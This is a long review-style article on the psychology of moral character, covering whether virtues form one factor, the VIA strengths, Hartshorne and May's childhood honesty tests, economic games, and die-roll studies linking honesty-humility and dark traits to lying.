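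Studies of more ordinary conduct suggest that altruism and antisocial behaviour are separate dimensions. *Altruism and Antisocial Behavior* tested whether they are opposite ends of one dimension and found them uncorrelated, with different personality traits and origins. *Psychopathy and Pride* reports positive correlations between heroic and antisocial behaviour in several samples of students and other adults. One possible reason is fearlessness, which could help someone commit a crime or run into a burning building. Kidney donors would need less of it because they have weeks to think.

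Kaufman and colleagues found a hint of the same thing. Bravery, one of the 24 character strengths they measured, correlated at .27 with the dark triad and at .05 with the light triad. But the medal-winning rescuers scored high on honesty-humility, which complicates this pattern. Fearlessness may make a rescue possible without determining whether a person will risk their life for a stranger.

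## Do the virtues form a single factor?

In Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*, the sophist Protagoras says that many people are brave but unjust. Socrates argues that courage, justice, temperance, piety and wisdom are all knowledge of what is good and bad, so whoever has one of them has them all. Aristotle reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He thought the virtues were distinct, but that exercising any of them properly takes practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a situation calls for. He also thought that anyone with practical wisdom has all the virtues. On his view, a soldier who fights fearlessly in an unjust cause has only a natural boldness that resembles courage.

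If Socrates is right, perfect measures of any two virtues should correlate at 1. On Aristotle's version, ordinary people, who lack practical wisdom, could have natural boldness, generosity and patience in any combination, so the correlations among these traits could be close to zero. His version also suggests that people with practical wisdom form a separate group that is high on every virtue. In *Using the VIA Classification to Advance a Psychological Science of Virtue*, McGrath and Brown (2020) report that two studies looked for such a group in questionnaire answers and found none, though McGrath and Brown acknowledge that it could be too small to detect. They also doubt that practical wisdom would behave like an ordinary general factor, and compare it to mathematics, which shapes the sciences but isn't what the sciences have in common.

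### Twenty-four strengths under six virtues

Most of the modern evidence is based on the VIA classification, which Christopher Peterson and Martin Seligman published in 2004. More than 50 scholars and clinicians helped them draw up a list of 24 character strengths, which are positively valued traits such as kindness and prudence. Peterson and Seligman grouped these strengths under six virtues that recur in Chinese, South Asian and Western religious and philosophical texts.

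| Virtue | Character strengths |
|---|---|
| Wisdom | Creativity, curiosity, judgment, love of learning, perspective |
| Courage | Bravery, perseverance, honesty, zest |
| Humanity | Love, kindness, social intelligence |
| Justice | Teamwork, fairness, leadership |
| Temperance | Forgiveness, modesty, prudence, self-regulation |
| Transcendence | Appreciation of beauty, gratitude, hope, humor, spirituality |

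Factor analyses of people's answers have not recovered these six groups, and Peterson and Seligman did not expect them to. They grouped strengths by meaning and treated the strengths under each virtue as alternative ways of having it. *The Structure of Character Strengths* (Najderska and Cieciuch, 2018) explains that someone can be courageous through bravery or through zest, so brave people need not be zestful. Strengths form a factor only if they tend to occur together in the same people. The failure to find six factors is therefore only weak evidence against the classification, but it does mean that the six virtues don't show which good traits go together in people.

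### From one component to five

The largest analysis is *Integrating psychological and cultural perspectives on virtue* (McGrath, 2014), which used four samples totaling 1,070,549 people. Robert McGrath is a senior scientist at the VIA Institute, which owns the main questionnaire. Two of the samples, 634,933 people in the United States and 434,518 elsewhere, answered that 240-statement questionnaire on a website. The other two samples were small but used different questionnaires. In one, 385 website visitors rated themselves on short descriptions of the strengths, and in the other, 713 homeowners in Oregon answered a version that included some reversed statements.

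McGrath summarized the 24 strength scores with one component, then two, and so on, to see how the broad components split. The single component, which he calls good character, captured 41% of the variance in the American sample. All 24 strengths loaded positively on it, from .77 for leadership to .37 for modesty. With two components, it split into goodness (teamwork, modesty, fairness) and inquisitiveness (curiosity, creativity). With three, goodness split into caring (kindness, love, gratitude) and self-control (prudence, self-regulation, perseverance), while inquisitiveness stayed much the same.

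This sequence appeared in all the samples, so McGrath favours three factors. His statistical tests for the number of factors were less consistent, suggesting five in the American sample and three in each of the small ones. His main method also forces the components to be uncorrelated, so it can show which strengths cluster but not whether caring people are more self-controlled than others.

Other researchers have settled on between one and five factors. Najderska and Cieciuch found four factors in a sample of 908 Poles, and these resembled the Big Five without neuroticism. *Psychometric Characteristics of the German Values in Action Inventory of Strengths* replicated a five-factor solution, but several strengths loaded about equally on two factors. In a Hungarian study, *Assessing character strengths in Hungary*, one common test for the number of factors indicated six and another indicated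 three.

Studies can also agree on the number of factors but disagree about their content. *Methodological Challenges in the Assessment of Good Character* (Partsch, 2023) reports a study of 944 Germans and 950 people in the UK that used a shorter questionnaire with half its statements reversed. It also found three factors, but they were positivity (forgiveness, zest, hope, love), dependability (prudence, modesty, honesty, fairness) and mastery (including judgment, creativity and bravery). Honesty is grouped with fairness and modesty here, much as it is in honesty-humility. In McGrath's American sample, honesty was grouped mainly with prudence and perseverance, and fairness mainly with kindness.

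### Positive correlations without a single factor

In Partsch's samples, the average correlation between two strengths was .31 in Germany and .36 in the UK. A few pairs correlated negatively, but none below -.16. The scales had only four statements each and an average reliability of about .75, so without random measurement error the averages would be about .41 and .47. Both are well above zero but well below the 1 that Socrates' version predicts.

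Strengths can all correlate positively with one another even when a single factor describes them poorly. Suppose kindness, fairness and forgiveness correlate at .60 with one another, and so do curiosity, creativity and love of learning. Each strength in the first group correlates at .30 with each in the second. All 15 correlations are positive, with an average of .42. A one-factor model with equal loadings would predict the same correlation, .42, for every pair, which is too low within the groups and too high between them.

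A bifactor model fits these numbers perfectly if each strength loads .55 on a general factor and .55 on a factor for its own group. The general factor alone produces the correlations between groups (.55² = .30), and the two factors together produce those within groups (.30 + .30 = .60). The general factor accounts for 58% of the variance in people's total scores, but only half of the variance shared by strengths in the same group.

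One could truthfully report from these data either that there is a general factor of virtue or that a single factor fails to explain them. Partsch's data are similar. The first component captured 36% of the variance in Germany and 40% in the UK, but in both countries two more components were clearly larger than those in random data, which suggests that something else also links the strengths.

### How moral is the general factor?

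The general factor of character strengths, like the general factor of personality, may reflect evaluative bias. McGrath thinks deliberate exaggeration is unlikely, because people chose to take a long questionnaire and gained nothing by lying, but he concedes that they might have deceived themselves. He also cites two studies from the 1980s in which removing the first factor from personality questionnaires tended to make them less valid, which suggests that this factor usually contains more substance than bias.

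A habit of agreeing with every statement can't explain much of the factor in Partsch's samples, because reversed statements cancel out most of that habit's effect. Ratings from other people, which McGrath suggests using, are needed to tell how much of the rest is bias.

The factor looks more like confidence and energy than a tendency to claim every desirable trait, because people with that tendency should have claimed modesty too. Modesty had the weakest loading in McGrath's American and Oregon samples, though not among the 385 website visitors, and a negligible one in Partsch's samples. McGrath's Oregon sample also supports this interpretation, since its members had completed other questionnaires over the previous ten years.

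| Correlation with | Good character (one component) | Goodness (two components) | Inquisitiveness (two components) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | .18 | .50 | -.11 |
| HEXACO agreeableness | .25 | .50 | -.03 |
| Extraversion | .52 | .00 | .63 |
| Friendly acts | .35 | .11 | .35 |
| Undependable acts | -.01 | -.20 | .12 |
| Drug use | -.06 | -.35 | .15 |

The component McGrath calls good character is a better predictor of how outgoing people are than of how honest they are, and it doesn't predict how often they reported acting undependably. It also correlated at .64 with a general factor of personality found in the same people's answers ten years earlier. Even if it contained no bias, it would be a poor measure of moral character. Goodness is a better measure, but the data are all self-reported, including the data on how people acted.

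### Comparing people with themselves

Ipsative scoring is one way to remove a general tendency to rate oneself highly. It subtracts a person's average across all the strengths from each of their scores. If Maria gives herself 4.5 for kindness and averages 4.0 overall, her ipsative score is 0.5. Peter, who gives himself 2.5 for kindness and averages 2.0, gets the same score.

This removes the bias, but it also removes any real difference in overall virtue. Someone equally high on every strength and someone equally low on every strength both score zero on all of them. The method also roughly determines how the scores will correlate. Each person's ipsative scores add up to zero, so if one strength is above their average, others must be below it. With 24 strengths of equal variance, the average correlation must be -1/23, or about -.04, whatever it was before.

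In the example with six strengths, ipsative scoring changes the correlation between kindness and curiosity from .30 to -.45, and the correlation between kindness and fairness from .60 to .17. A researcher who saw only these scores might conclude that kind people tend to be less curious, when the original scores showed the opposite. Maria can use ipsative scores to see whether kindness is one of her stronger points, but researchers can't use them to test whether people high in one virtue tend to be high in others.

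Partsch's study used a milder form in an additional analysis of the individual statements, subtracting each person's average answer before reverse-scoring any statements. Since half the statements were reversed, that average mainly reflects how readily someone agrees, and removing it leaves a general factor in place.

### Bravery awards and caring awards

If the virtues formed a single factor, people who are outstanding in different virtues should have similar characters. In 2007, Lawrence Walker and Jeremy Frimer published a study of Canadians who had received national awards, either for bravery in risking their lives to save someone or for caring through long service to others. The caring award winners tended to be more nurturing and the bravery award winners more dominant.

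In 2010 Walker, Frimer and William Dunlop sorted 50 of these award winners by personality alone and found three types. Communal winners focused strongly on relationships. Deliberative winners reasoned in sophisticated ways about morality and wanted to develop themselves. The third type, which they called ordinary, had fairly commonplace personalities. This last group fits the idea that a situation can sometimes lead someone with an unremarkable personality to do something exceptional.

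Long service may depend more on character. Walker (2023) describes a later study that grouped winners of caring awards and comparison participants by personality, without using who had won an award. Two groups emerged, one made up mostly of award winners and the other mostly of comparison participants.

The variety among award winners counts against the strong claim that the virtues are a single trait, but not against a moderate general factor. McGrath's loadings imply a correlation of about .37 between bravery and kindness. People three standard deviations above average in bravery would, on average, be only about 1.1 standard deviations above average in kindness, so we should expect them to differ from people chosen for exceptional kindness. A single rescue is weak evidence that someone is brave in general. Any sorting of 50 people into types could also change in a different sample of 50.

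### Less coherent, or more widely sampled?

Character strengths seem to correlate with one another slightly less strongly than dark traits do. Horsten and colleagues found that four dark scales typically correlate at .90 with the full set of 16, which implies an average correlation of roughly .42 between scales. For the 24 strengths, the size of McGrath's first component implies an average correlation of at most .38 in the American sample and .31 in the Oregon sample.

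But researchers chose the dark traits because they all involve harming or exploiting other people, whereas the VIA list includes humor, love of learning and appreciation of beauty. A fairer comparison would use only the strengths that concern how someone treats others. McGrath's three-component loadings imply that fairness, forgiveness, honesty, kindness and teamwork have an average correlation of about .55 in the American sample and .48 in the Oregon sample. Adding modesty lowers these figures to .51 and .41. These estimates are probably a little too high, because components include some of the variance unique to each scale, but they are about as high as the figure for dark traits.

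Widening the list of bad traits should make them more loosely connected. For example, low scores on the 24 VIA strengths would give a list of 24 failings, including incuriosity, laziness and a lack of humor. These failings would be exactly as loosely connected as the strengths are, because reversing both scales leaves their correlation unchanged. This list would not match the dark traits, since cruelty is more than a lack of kindness, but it suggests that most of the apparent difference between good and dark traits comes from which traits researchers chose to include.

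Breadth also affects how well one virtue predicts another. In the American sample, the loadings imply a correlation of about .48 between honesty and kindness, but only .15 between love of learning and kindness. If those figures are right, about two thirds of people above average in honesty are also above average in kindness, compared with 55% of people above average in love of learning.

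## Is a person who is honest in one setting honest in another?

Nearly all the correlations between character strengths come from questionnaires. People who rate their own honesty are averaging their conduct over many years, and they may rate it too generously. Researchers can instead give people a chance to cheat and record who does. If honesty is a stable trait, children who cheat on a vocabulary test should also be more likely to pocket a stray coin. The idea that honest people are also kind assumes that honesty carries over from one situation to another.

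### The Character Education Inquiry

In the 1920s most American school systems required some form of character education, with little evidence that it worked. The psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May set out to measure children's moral conduct directly, and published their results in three volumes between 1928 and 1930. Fairchild's (2006) doctoral thesis on the project's influence describes its methods at length. The studies of deceit covered 10,865 pupils in 23 school populations, including an orphanage, village schools and expensive private schools. Each child spent about four hours on the tests.

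Hartshorne and May wanted situations that felt natural and aroused no suspicion but still left a clear record. In one, children took a vocabulary test, and the researchers secretly copied their papers. At a later lesson, the children got their papers back and marked them unsupervised with an answer key. Any answer that differed from the copy was evidence of cheating. In another, children tried to solve a puzzle with their eyes closed. For one wooden puzzle, the chance of succeeding three times in a row without peeping was 1 in 4,096.

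To test for stealing, the researchers gave each child a numbered box of puzzles and a dime that seemed to be left over from a puzzle the class wasn't using. The children returned the boxes to a large container at the front of the room, and the researchers checked which dimes were missing. They tested lying partly by asking children whether they had cheated. The full set of tests included 22 opportunities to cheat in class, four in athletic contests, two in party games and one in homework, and three opportunities to steal.

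The average correlation between two honesty tests was only .23, about the same as between two Big Five traits. If the scores follow bell curves, about 57% of children who are more honest than average on one test are also more honest than average on another.

Hartshorne and May concluded that neither honesty nor deceit is a unified trait. Under their "doctrine of specificity", conduct depends more on circumstances than on "any mysterious entity residing within the child". They thought it depended on the situation, what the child had learned in similar situations, and whether the child saw what the behaviour implied. They reached the same conclusion about charity and self-control. In one test of charity, children received a pencil case with ten useful items and could anonymously give any of them to poorer schools. In a test of self-control, each child took a long series of written tests with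 a small combination safe on the desk. The researchers told the children that they would get the penny inside if they could open the safe, but that they mustn't touch it until the other tests were over. They then noted whether the dial had moved.

Some of their other findings fit this doctrine poorly. They reported that deception ran in families about as strongly as eye colour, and that more intelligent children tended to be more honest. Something about the child or the home must have affected behaviour in more than one situation, though siblings could have learned the same specific habits.

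The doctrine also conflates two effects of a situation, which can change how much pupils cheat overall and which pupils cheat more than others. Time magazine reported on tests that May gave to 245 pupils at a Manhattan public school. Even when teachers watched closely, 3% cheated, and the cheaters used the opportunity when teachers left the room or stopped paying attention. If 30% of a class cheated without supervision, including the 3% who cheated under supervision, the situation would change the amount of cheating tenfold, but the most dishonest pupils would be the same in both cases. Only the correlations between tests bear on whether honesty is a trait, and the correlation of .23 is low but not zero.

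### One test or nine?

In 1963 Roger Burton reanalysed the more reliable of Hartshorne and May's tests. The first component accounted for somewhat more than a third of the variance, which he took as evidence that children differ in a general tendency to resist temptation, though not a strong one. The original correlations would produce a component of about this size, since with six tests that all correlate at .23, the first component captures (1 + 5 × .23) / 6, or 36%, of the variance. Burton and the original researchers disagreed mostly about how to describe a correlation of this size.

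Walter Mischel widened the dispute to personality in general. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), he argued that correlations between behaviour in different situations, or between questionnaires and behaviour, seldom exceed about .30. If so, the broad traits that psychologists used to explain conduct predicted very little of it. The book began the person–situation debate.

Seymour Epstein replied that a single act is usually too unreliable and too narrow to measure a trait. Whether a child takes a dime on a particular morning depends on who is sitting nearby, whether the child wants sweets and many other accidents. These accidents should largely cancel out over many tests.

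The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the improvement. Suppose that every test has a variance of 1 and that every pair correlates at *r*. The total of *k* tests then has a variance of *k* + *k*(*k* - 1)*r*, because each test contributes its own variance and each pair contributes its covariance. The covariance between this total and the total of *k* other tests is *k*²*r*. Dividing the second expression by the first gives the correlation between the two totals, which is the reliability of either:

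reliability = *k·r* / (1 + (*k* - 1)*·r*).

For nine tests with *r* = .23, this is 2.07 / 2.84, or about .73. A child's average over nine tests therefore predicts the same child's average over nine others well. It predicts what the child will do on one new test much less well, with an expected correlation of √(.73 × .23), or .41.

| Tests averaged | Correlation with the average of as many other tests | Correlation with one new test |
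|---|---|---|
| 1 | .23 | .23 |
| 3 | .47 | .33 |
| 9 | .73 | .41 |
| 20 | .86 | .44 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | .48 |

Both sides could therefore cite Hartshorne and May's data. Mischel's case rests on the last column, where the values never exceed .48 however much one knows about a child's general honesty. Epstein's rests on the middle column, where the differences between children become almost perfectly predictable. Mischel was asking what someone will do next, while Epstein was asking how someone behaves on the whole.

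Epstein's reply holds only if the nine tests are different situations. Averaging nine repetitions of the same test reduces the effect of chance, but it keeps whatever is peculiar to that test, such as a child's dislike of failing at puzzles. Suppose that the same test given twice would correlate at .70. Then 23% of the variance in a score reflects general honesty, 47% a stable response to that kind of test, and 30% chance. Even if researchers repeated two different tests endlessly and averaged the results, the correlation between them would rise only to .23 / .70, or .33. A boy could be reliably honest about money but dishonest about schoolwork. Epstein warned that combining behaviour inappropriately loses information and can make predictions less valid.

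The reliability of the average also doesn't show why the tests correlate. May held that habits are specific and carry over only between situations that share elements. Such habits could produce the same correlations, and so the same reliability, as a single disposition would. Thomson's account of mental tests is similar.

Many personality psychologists now accept much of both positions. In William Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme's whole trait theory, a trait is the distribution of a person's behaviour over many moments. An honest person behaves honestly more often than most people, but may still lie for a strong enough reason, such as avoiding disapproval. On this view, a person's behaviour can vary widely from one situation to the next even though there are stable differences between people.

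### Sharing, helping and punishing

Later researchers have run similar tests on adults, usually with money, and have usually measured generosity or cooperation instead of honesty. In one of the largest, published in 2014, Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand collected thousands of decisions from more than 1,400 people playing economic games for money. In the dictator game, for example, a player receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, who receives more than was sent and decides how much to return.

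Peysakhovich and colleagues found that people who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others. These people also described themselves as more cooperative and worked harder on a separate task that helped the researchers. Decisions made an average of 124 days apart correlated about as strongly as decisions made at the same time. The researchers called this stable tendency the "cooperative phenotype". Cooperative people were no more likely than others, however, to pay to punish someone who had behaved unfairly.

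Economic games resemble one another, so the correlations between them could come from how people approach games and not from how they treat people. McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) tested this with 276 participants who played the dictator and trust games. They extracted a general factor from the decisions and found that it was moderately related to participants' ratings of their own altruism, trust and trustworthiness, and to their peers' ratings of them. The peer ratings are the better evidence, as they are for the general factor of personality.

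*The Structure of Human Prosociality* (Böckler, Tusche and Singer, 2016) used a wider range of tasks. In the study, 329 German adults (average age about 41) completed 14 measures. These included economic games, a computer maze in which players could spend their own keys to clear a stranger's path, and a task in which they could donate up to 50 cents to each of several real charities. The table gives some correlations for the first 187 participants.

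| | Helping in the maze | Donating to charity | Punishing someone who shared unfairly with them | Describing oneself as helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in the dictator game | .32 | .16 | -.12 | .14 |
| Helping in the maze | | .08 | -.26 | -.02 |
| Donating to charity | | | -.18 | .19 |

Böckler and colleagues grouped six measures of giving, helping and trusting under altruistic behaviour. The correlations among the six average .20 in the first group of participants and .15 in the second, slightly below the .23 that Hartshorne and May found among children almost ninety years earlier. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an average of the six measures would have a reliability of only .60 in the first group and .51 in the second. A couple of the measures used imaginary money, so the figures for real sacrifices could differ somewhat.

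Punishment was again separate. People who punished someone for treating them unfairly also tended to punish someone for treating a third person unfairly (.58), but they weren't more generous. This makes sense because someone might punish an unfair player to defend a norm, to get revenge or to avoid looking weak, and only the first is obviously prosocial.

Their analysis produced four factors, which they called altruistic, norm-motivated, strategic and self-reported prosocial behaviour. The norm-motivated factor consists almost entirely of the two punishment measures. The strategic factor is doubtful. One of its main measures is giving under threat of punishment minus giving in the dictator game, so the factor is partly built from a measure of altruism. In the second group, this measure's standardized loading was about 9, which would require a negative error variance. *Distinct mental trainings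 differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour* (Böckler, Tusche and colleagues, 2018), which reports their later training study, distinguishes only the other three facets.

The relation between people's behaviour and their self-descriptions is also less clear than four separate factors suggest. In Böckler and colleagues' first analysis, scores on the altruistic and self-reported factors were uncorrelated. Women described themselves as more prosocial than men did, but behaved less altruistically in the tasks. Critics who reanalysed the published correlations without the doubtful factors estimated a latent correlation of about .50 between altruistic behaviour and self-description. If they are right, there is a general tendency to be prosocial, but single tasks and short questionnaires measure it so poorly that it can seem absent.

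### Predicting a single act

These results matter most when someone has to predict one important decision, such as whether an official will accept a large bribe. Suppose that 10% of officials would accept it, that each has taken nine varied honesty tests, and that refusing the bribe is as closely related to the tests as the tests are to one another. If the tendency to accept follows a bell curve, an official whose average score is one standard deviation above the mean has about a 3% chance of accepting, compared with about 17% for an official one standard deviation below.

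A difference of this size would be valuable to anyone choosing whom to appoint, but the appointment would still be risky, because about a fifth of those who would accept the bribe have above-average honesty scores. The calculation is probably optimistic, too, because someone who wouldn't cheat on a schoolroom puzzle for a small sum might still accept a large bribe. Watching how people handle real money and pressure should help more than adding puzzles. Even a perfect measure of general honesty, whether a set of tests or a questionnaire, could not exceed the ceiling of .48. This may partly explain why personality scores predict cheating only weakly.

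Inferring one virtue from a single example of another is even harder. McGrath's loadings imply a correlation of about .48 between people's scores for honesty and kindness. If this is the true correlation between the two traits, and individual kind acts correlate with one another at .23, as the honesty tests do, then one honest act and one kind act will correlate at about .48 × .23, or .11. About 54% of the people who behave more honestly than average on one occasion would then behave more kindly than average on another, compared with 50% by chance.

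## Do honesty-humility and dark traits predict who cheats and lies?

Hartshorne and May caught individual cheats by secretly copying children's papers. Many recent studies of adults instead make it impossible to catch anyone. A participant rolls a die or tosses a coin in private, reports the result, and gets money for some results but not for others, so anyone who loses can claim to have won. The task therefore mostly tests honesty rather than fear of getting caught, but researchers can't tell who lied and can only estimate how many people did.

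### Counting liars without identifying them

Let *p* be the chance of winning honestly, which the die or coin fixes in advance, and *q* the share of participants who report a win. If nobody who wins denies it, the reported wins come from real winners and from losers who lie. Writing *d* for the share of losers who lie,

*q* = *p* + (1 - *p*)*d*, so *d* = (*q* - *p*) / (1 - *p*).

Suppose 100 people have a one in four chance of winning (*p* = .25) and 55 of them report a win (*q* = .55). About 25 won and 75 lost, so about 30 of the 75 losers lied, and *d* = .30 / .75 = .40. Winning is random, so presumably about 40% of the winners would also have lied if they had lost. About 25 of the 55 people who report a win (45%) are telling the truth.

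With only 100 people, this estimate has a standard error of √(*q*(1 - *q*)/100) / (1 - *p*), or about .07, so the true share of liars could easily be from 27% to 53%.

Luck also hides part of any link with personality. People who are prepared to lie always report a win, but the others report one with probability *p*. The two groups therefore differ by only 1 - *p* in how often they report winning, and the honest wins add variation that no personality trait can predict. Working this through, a trait's correlation with being prepared to lie shrinks by a factor of

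√((1 - *p*)*d* / *q*),

which is the square root of the share of reported wins that are lies. In the example that is √(30/55), or .74, so a true correlation of .30 would look like .22. A coin toss is worse. If 40% of losers lie again, 70 out of 100 people report a win, but only 20 of those reports are lies. The factor is .53, and the same correlation of .30 would look like .16.

### Sixteen experiments on honesty-humility

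Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, built this formula into their statistical model, which let them estimate how personality relates to lying itself and not just to reported wins. They combined the raw data from 16 experiments, 5,002 reports in all. The participants had answered a HEXACO questionnaire, and in most of the experiments a win paid €5. They estimated that 26% of people were prepared to lie (plausible range 19% to 34%).

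Honesty-humility was clearly the best predictor. The odds of being prepared to lie roughly halved with each standard deviation higher in honesty-humility (an odds ratio of 0.53). The odds here are the number of people who would lie divided by the number who wouldn't. The first column of figures below comes from the paper, and the second applies the formula above to a task with a one in four chance of winning.

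| Honesty-humility | Prepared to lie | Reported wins that are lies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below average | 54% | 62% |
| 1 below | 38% | 53% |
| 1 above | 15% | 31% |
| 2 above | 9% | 20% |

If honesty-humility follows a bell curve, these figures imply that about 35% of people below average on it would lie, compared with 17% of people above average. About a third of the people who would lie are above average in honesty-humility.

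The other broad traits hardly mattered. Big Five agreeableness had an odds ratio of 0.75 in the five datasets that measured it, but this moved to 0.97, or practically no effect, once honesty-humility was in the model. HEXACO conscientiousness moved from 0.86 to 0.94. Lee and Ashton had suggested that fear or a liking for rules would restrain people low in honesty-humility, so anxious or conscientious people would lie less than others with the same low score. Heck and colleagues found evidence against both ideas. The result for fear isn't surprising, because nobody can get caught in the task.

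The modesty facet of honesty-humility predicted lying about as well as the fairness facet did (odds ratios of 0.64 and 0.63), though its statements are about feeling special or superior, not about cheating. Each of the four facets also improved the prediction when all were in the model. This suggests that the result isn't merely circular. The questionnaire does include a statement about stealing a million dollars, and people who admit they would steal can be expected to lie about a die, but that overlap doesn't explain the result for modesty. The facet scores are rough because each rests on only two or three statements, but the result is evidence from behavior, and not just from a questionnaire, that modesty and honesty go together.

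The link between questionnaire answers and lying does not seem to come from participants trying to stay consistent with what they had just answered, because it was no weaker in the half of the experiments where at least two weeks separated the questionnaire from the task. A more serious limitation is that 13 of the 16 datasets came at least partly from the four researchers themselves, so the result depends heavily on a small group of laboratories, although the data are public.

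### Sharing money with strangers

Honesty-humility is supposed to be a tendency not to exploit people, so it should also predict how people treat others when they can't gain by lying. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) pooled 770 studies of economic games and compared 51 traits. Besides the dictator and trust games, the studies covered the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. They also covered social dilemmas, in which each player does best by being selfish but the group does best if everyone cooperates.

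Across all the games, honesty-humility correlated at .20 with generous or cooperative behaviour after correction for random error in the measures (.17 without it). Among the eight broad traits, none did better. The correlation varied a good deal with the decision that players faced:

| Decision | Honesty-humility | Big Five agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| How much to give in the dictator game | .26 | .16 |
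| How much to return in the trust game | .22 | .13 |
| Whether to cooperate in a social dilemma | .18 | .07 |
| How much to send in the trust game | .11 | .09 |
| How much to offer in the ultimatum game | .09 | .08 |
| Whether to accept an offer in the ultimatum game | .02 | .07 |

In the dictator game, a player can keep everything and the other person can do nothing about it. In the ultimatum game, even a greedy player has a reason to offer a decent share, because the other player might reject a stingy one. The player deciding whether to accept an offer has nobody to exploit. The correlations with honesty-humility follow this order quite closely, from strongest to weakest, as Thielmann and colleagues had predicted from the trait's definition. This pattern is better evidence than the average correlation, because there is no obvious reason why a general habit of claiming to be nice would matter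 more in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game.

Honesty-humility will look like a weak predictor of good behaviour wherever people gain nothing by being selfish, because someone who is honest mainly out of prudence behaves just like a sincerely honest person as long as others can retaliate.

### What the dark traits predict

In the same meta-analysis, the dark traits correlated with selfish play about as strongly as honesty-humility did with generous play. Before correction for error, prosocial behaviour correlated at -.16 with Machiavellianism, -.15 with psychopathy, -.10 with narcissism and -.18 with sadism, though only eight samples measured sadism. The narcissism results varied widely between studies, perhaps because some narcissism scales mostly measure self-admiration.

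Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler tested the dark factor (D) with real money in their 2018 paper. In their second study, people higher in D were more selfish when dividing money with someone else. In the third, which is one of the 16 studies that Heck and colleagues reanalysed, people higher in D were more likely to lie for a prize. The third study's 882 participants had a one in four chance of winning €5, and 37% claimed to have won, so only about 17% of the losers lied. Two thirds of the claimed wins were therefore true, which would have made a real correlation of .30 between D and lying look like .17.

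Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck (2024), in *Filling in the missing pieces*, gave a larger group of 1,916 people two chances to lie for money, about five weeks apart. All the dark tetrad traits were related to lying, but almost entirely through the part they share, which is D. If that holds up, a person's narcissism helps predict their lying mostly because narcissists tend to have some of the general disregard for others that D describes. The theory of D predicts this result, which is more convincing than a good fit to a questionnaire because the researchers registered their predictions before analysing the data.

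The study also settles part of the dispute about agreeableness. Hilbig and colleagues used six measures of Big Five agreeableness, several of which predicted lying. Adding honesty-humility to any of these measures improved the prediction, but none of them added anything to honesty-humility alone.

It is less clear whether D or honesty-humility predicts lying better. *The correlation of honesty-humility and learning goals with academic cheating* (Reinhardt, Trnka and Reinhard, 2022) reports that Pfattheicher and colleagues found honesty-humility to be a stronger predictor of cheating than narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and sadism. That would make sense for a die roll, where lying takes money only from a research budget, so someone who enjoys hurting people gets nothing extra out of it. D should predict cheating better, relative to honesty-humility, when the cheating visibly harms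 a person.

For more serious conduct, researchers mostly have to rely on records or on what people admit. *The dark triad of personality and criminal and delinquent behavior* combined 39 studies with 15,862 people and found a correlation of .23 between the dark triad and crime that led to arrest, with psychopathy the strongest predictor. Arrest depends on getting caught as well as on committing a crime, so psychopathy may be the strongest predictor partly because impulsive psychopaths are easier to catch than careful Machiavellians.

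Converting the odds ratios from the lying experiments into approximate correlations between each trait and willingness to lie makes these results easier to compare. The table omits plus and minus signs. In every row, worse conduct goes with lower honesty-humility, agreeableness or conscientiousness, or with more of the dark trait.

| Trait | Conduct | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
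| Honesty-humility | Lying for money, with luck removed | .26 | 7% |
| Big Five agreeableness | Lying for money, with luck removed | .12 | 2% |
| HEXACO conscientiousness | Lying for money, with luck removed | .07 | less than 1% |
| Honesty-humility | Selfish choices in games | .17 | 3% |
| Big Five agreeableness | Selfish choices in games | .10 | 1% |
| Machiavellianism | Selfish choices in games | .16 | 3% |
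| Psychopathy | Selfish choices in games | .15 | 2% |
| Narcissism | Selfish choices in games | .10 | 1% |
| Dark triad | Crime leading to arrest | .23 | 5% |

These numbers are small, but most of the lying results come from a single report, and the ceiling for predicting a single act is low (.48 in Hartshorne and May's tests). *Cheat, cheat, repeat* (Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues, 2024) found notable consistency across lying tasks that closely resemble one another, so the ceiling may be higher for those. In either case, .26 is a reasonable result for a ten-statement questionnaire.

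### Small prizes and null results

The size of the prize seems to have less effect on lying than one might expect. This matters because five euros is a small prize, and people might lie more or less often if more were at stake. The highest rate of lying in any of the 16 experiments, about 48% by the formula above, was in a coin toss for 25 cents. Heck and colleagues cite two studies from 2017 in which the share of people who lied stayed fairly stable when the prize rose substantially.

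But the total can stay stable even if different people are lying. One of those two studies, by Hilbig and Thielmann, suggests that some people lie more as the prize grows while others lie less. If so, the people who lie for €5 are partly different from those who would lie for €5,000, and the link with honesty-humility could be stronger or weaker for large sums.

The share of liars varies a lot between groups, even with the same prize. Ten of the 16 experiments offered €5 and a one in four chance of winning, and the estimated share of liars ranged from 2% in a sample of 650 people to 37% in one of 57. Estimates from the smallest samples are unreliable, but chance can't explain the whole range. The 38% and 15% may therefore not hold in a new group, and the gap between high and low scorers is better established than either figure.

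Null results need similar care. Studies of honesty-humility and cheating before 2018 had a median of 196 participants. In a die-roll task with a one in four chance of winning, the true correlation of about -.26 between honesty-humility and cheating would appear as roughly -.17, and a study of that size would fail to find a significant link about a third of the time. If another trait had a true correlation of .10 with lying, the same study would miss it about 85% of the time. Simulations by Heck and colleagues show that when the real effect is small, their test typically leans towards "no effect" in samples of up to 800. The inconsistent earlier results for agreeableness and conscientiousness are therefore about what we should expect from small effects and small samples.

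The null results from larger samples are more believable. Nearly 5,000 reports gave clear evidence against an effect of emotionality. Hilbig and colleagues also found no relation between lying and self-control, although people often explain cheating as a failure to resist temptation. Perhaps a private die roll requires little restraint because most people either have decided that lying about it is acceptable or are not tempted to lie.

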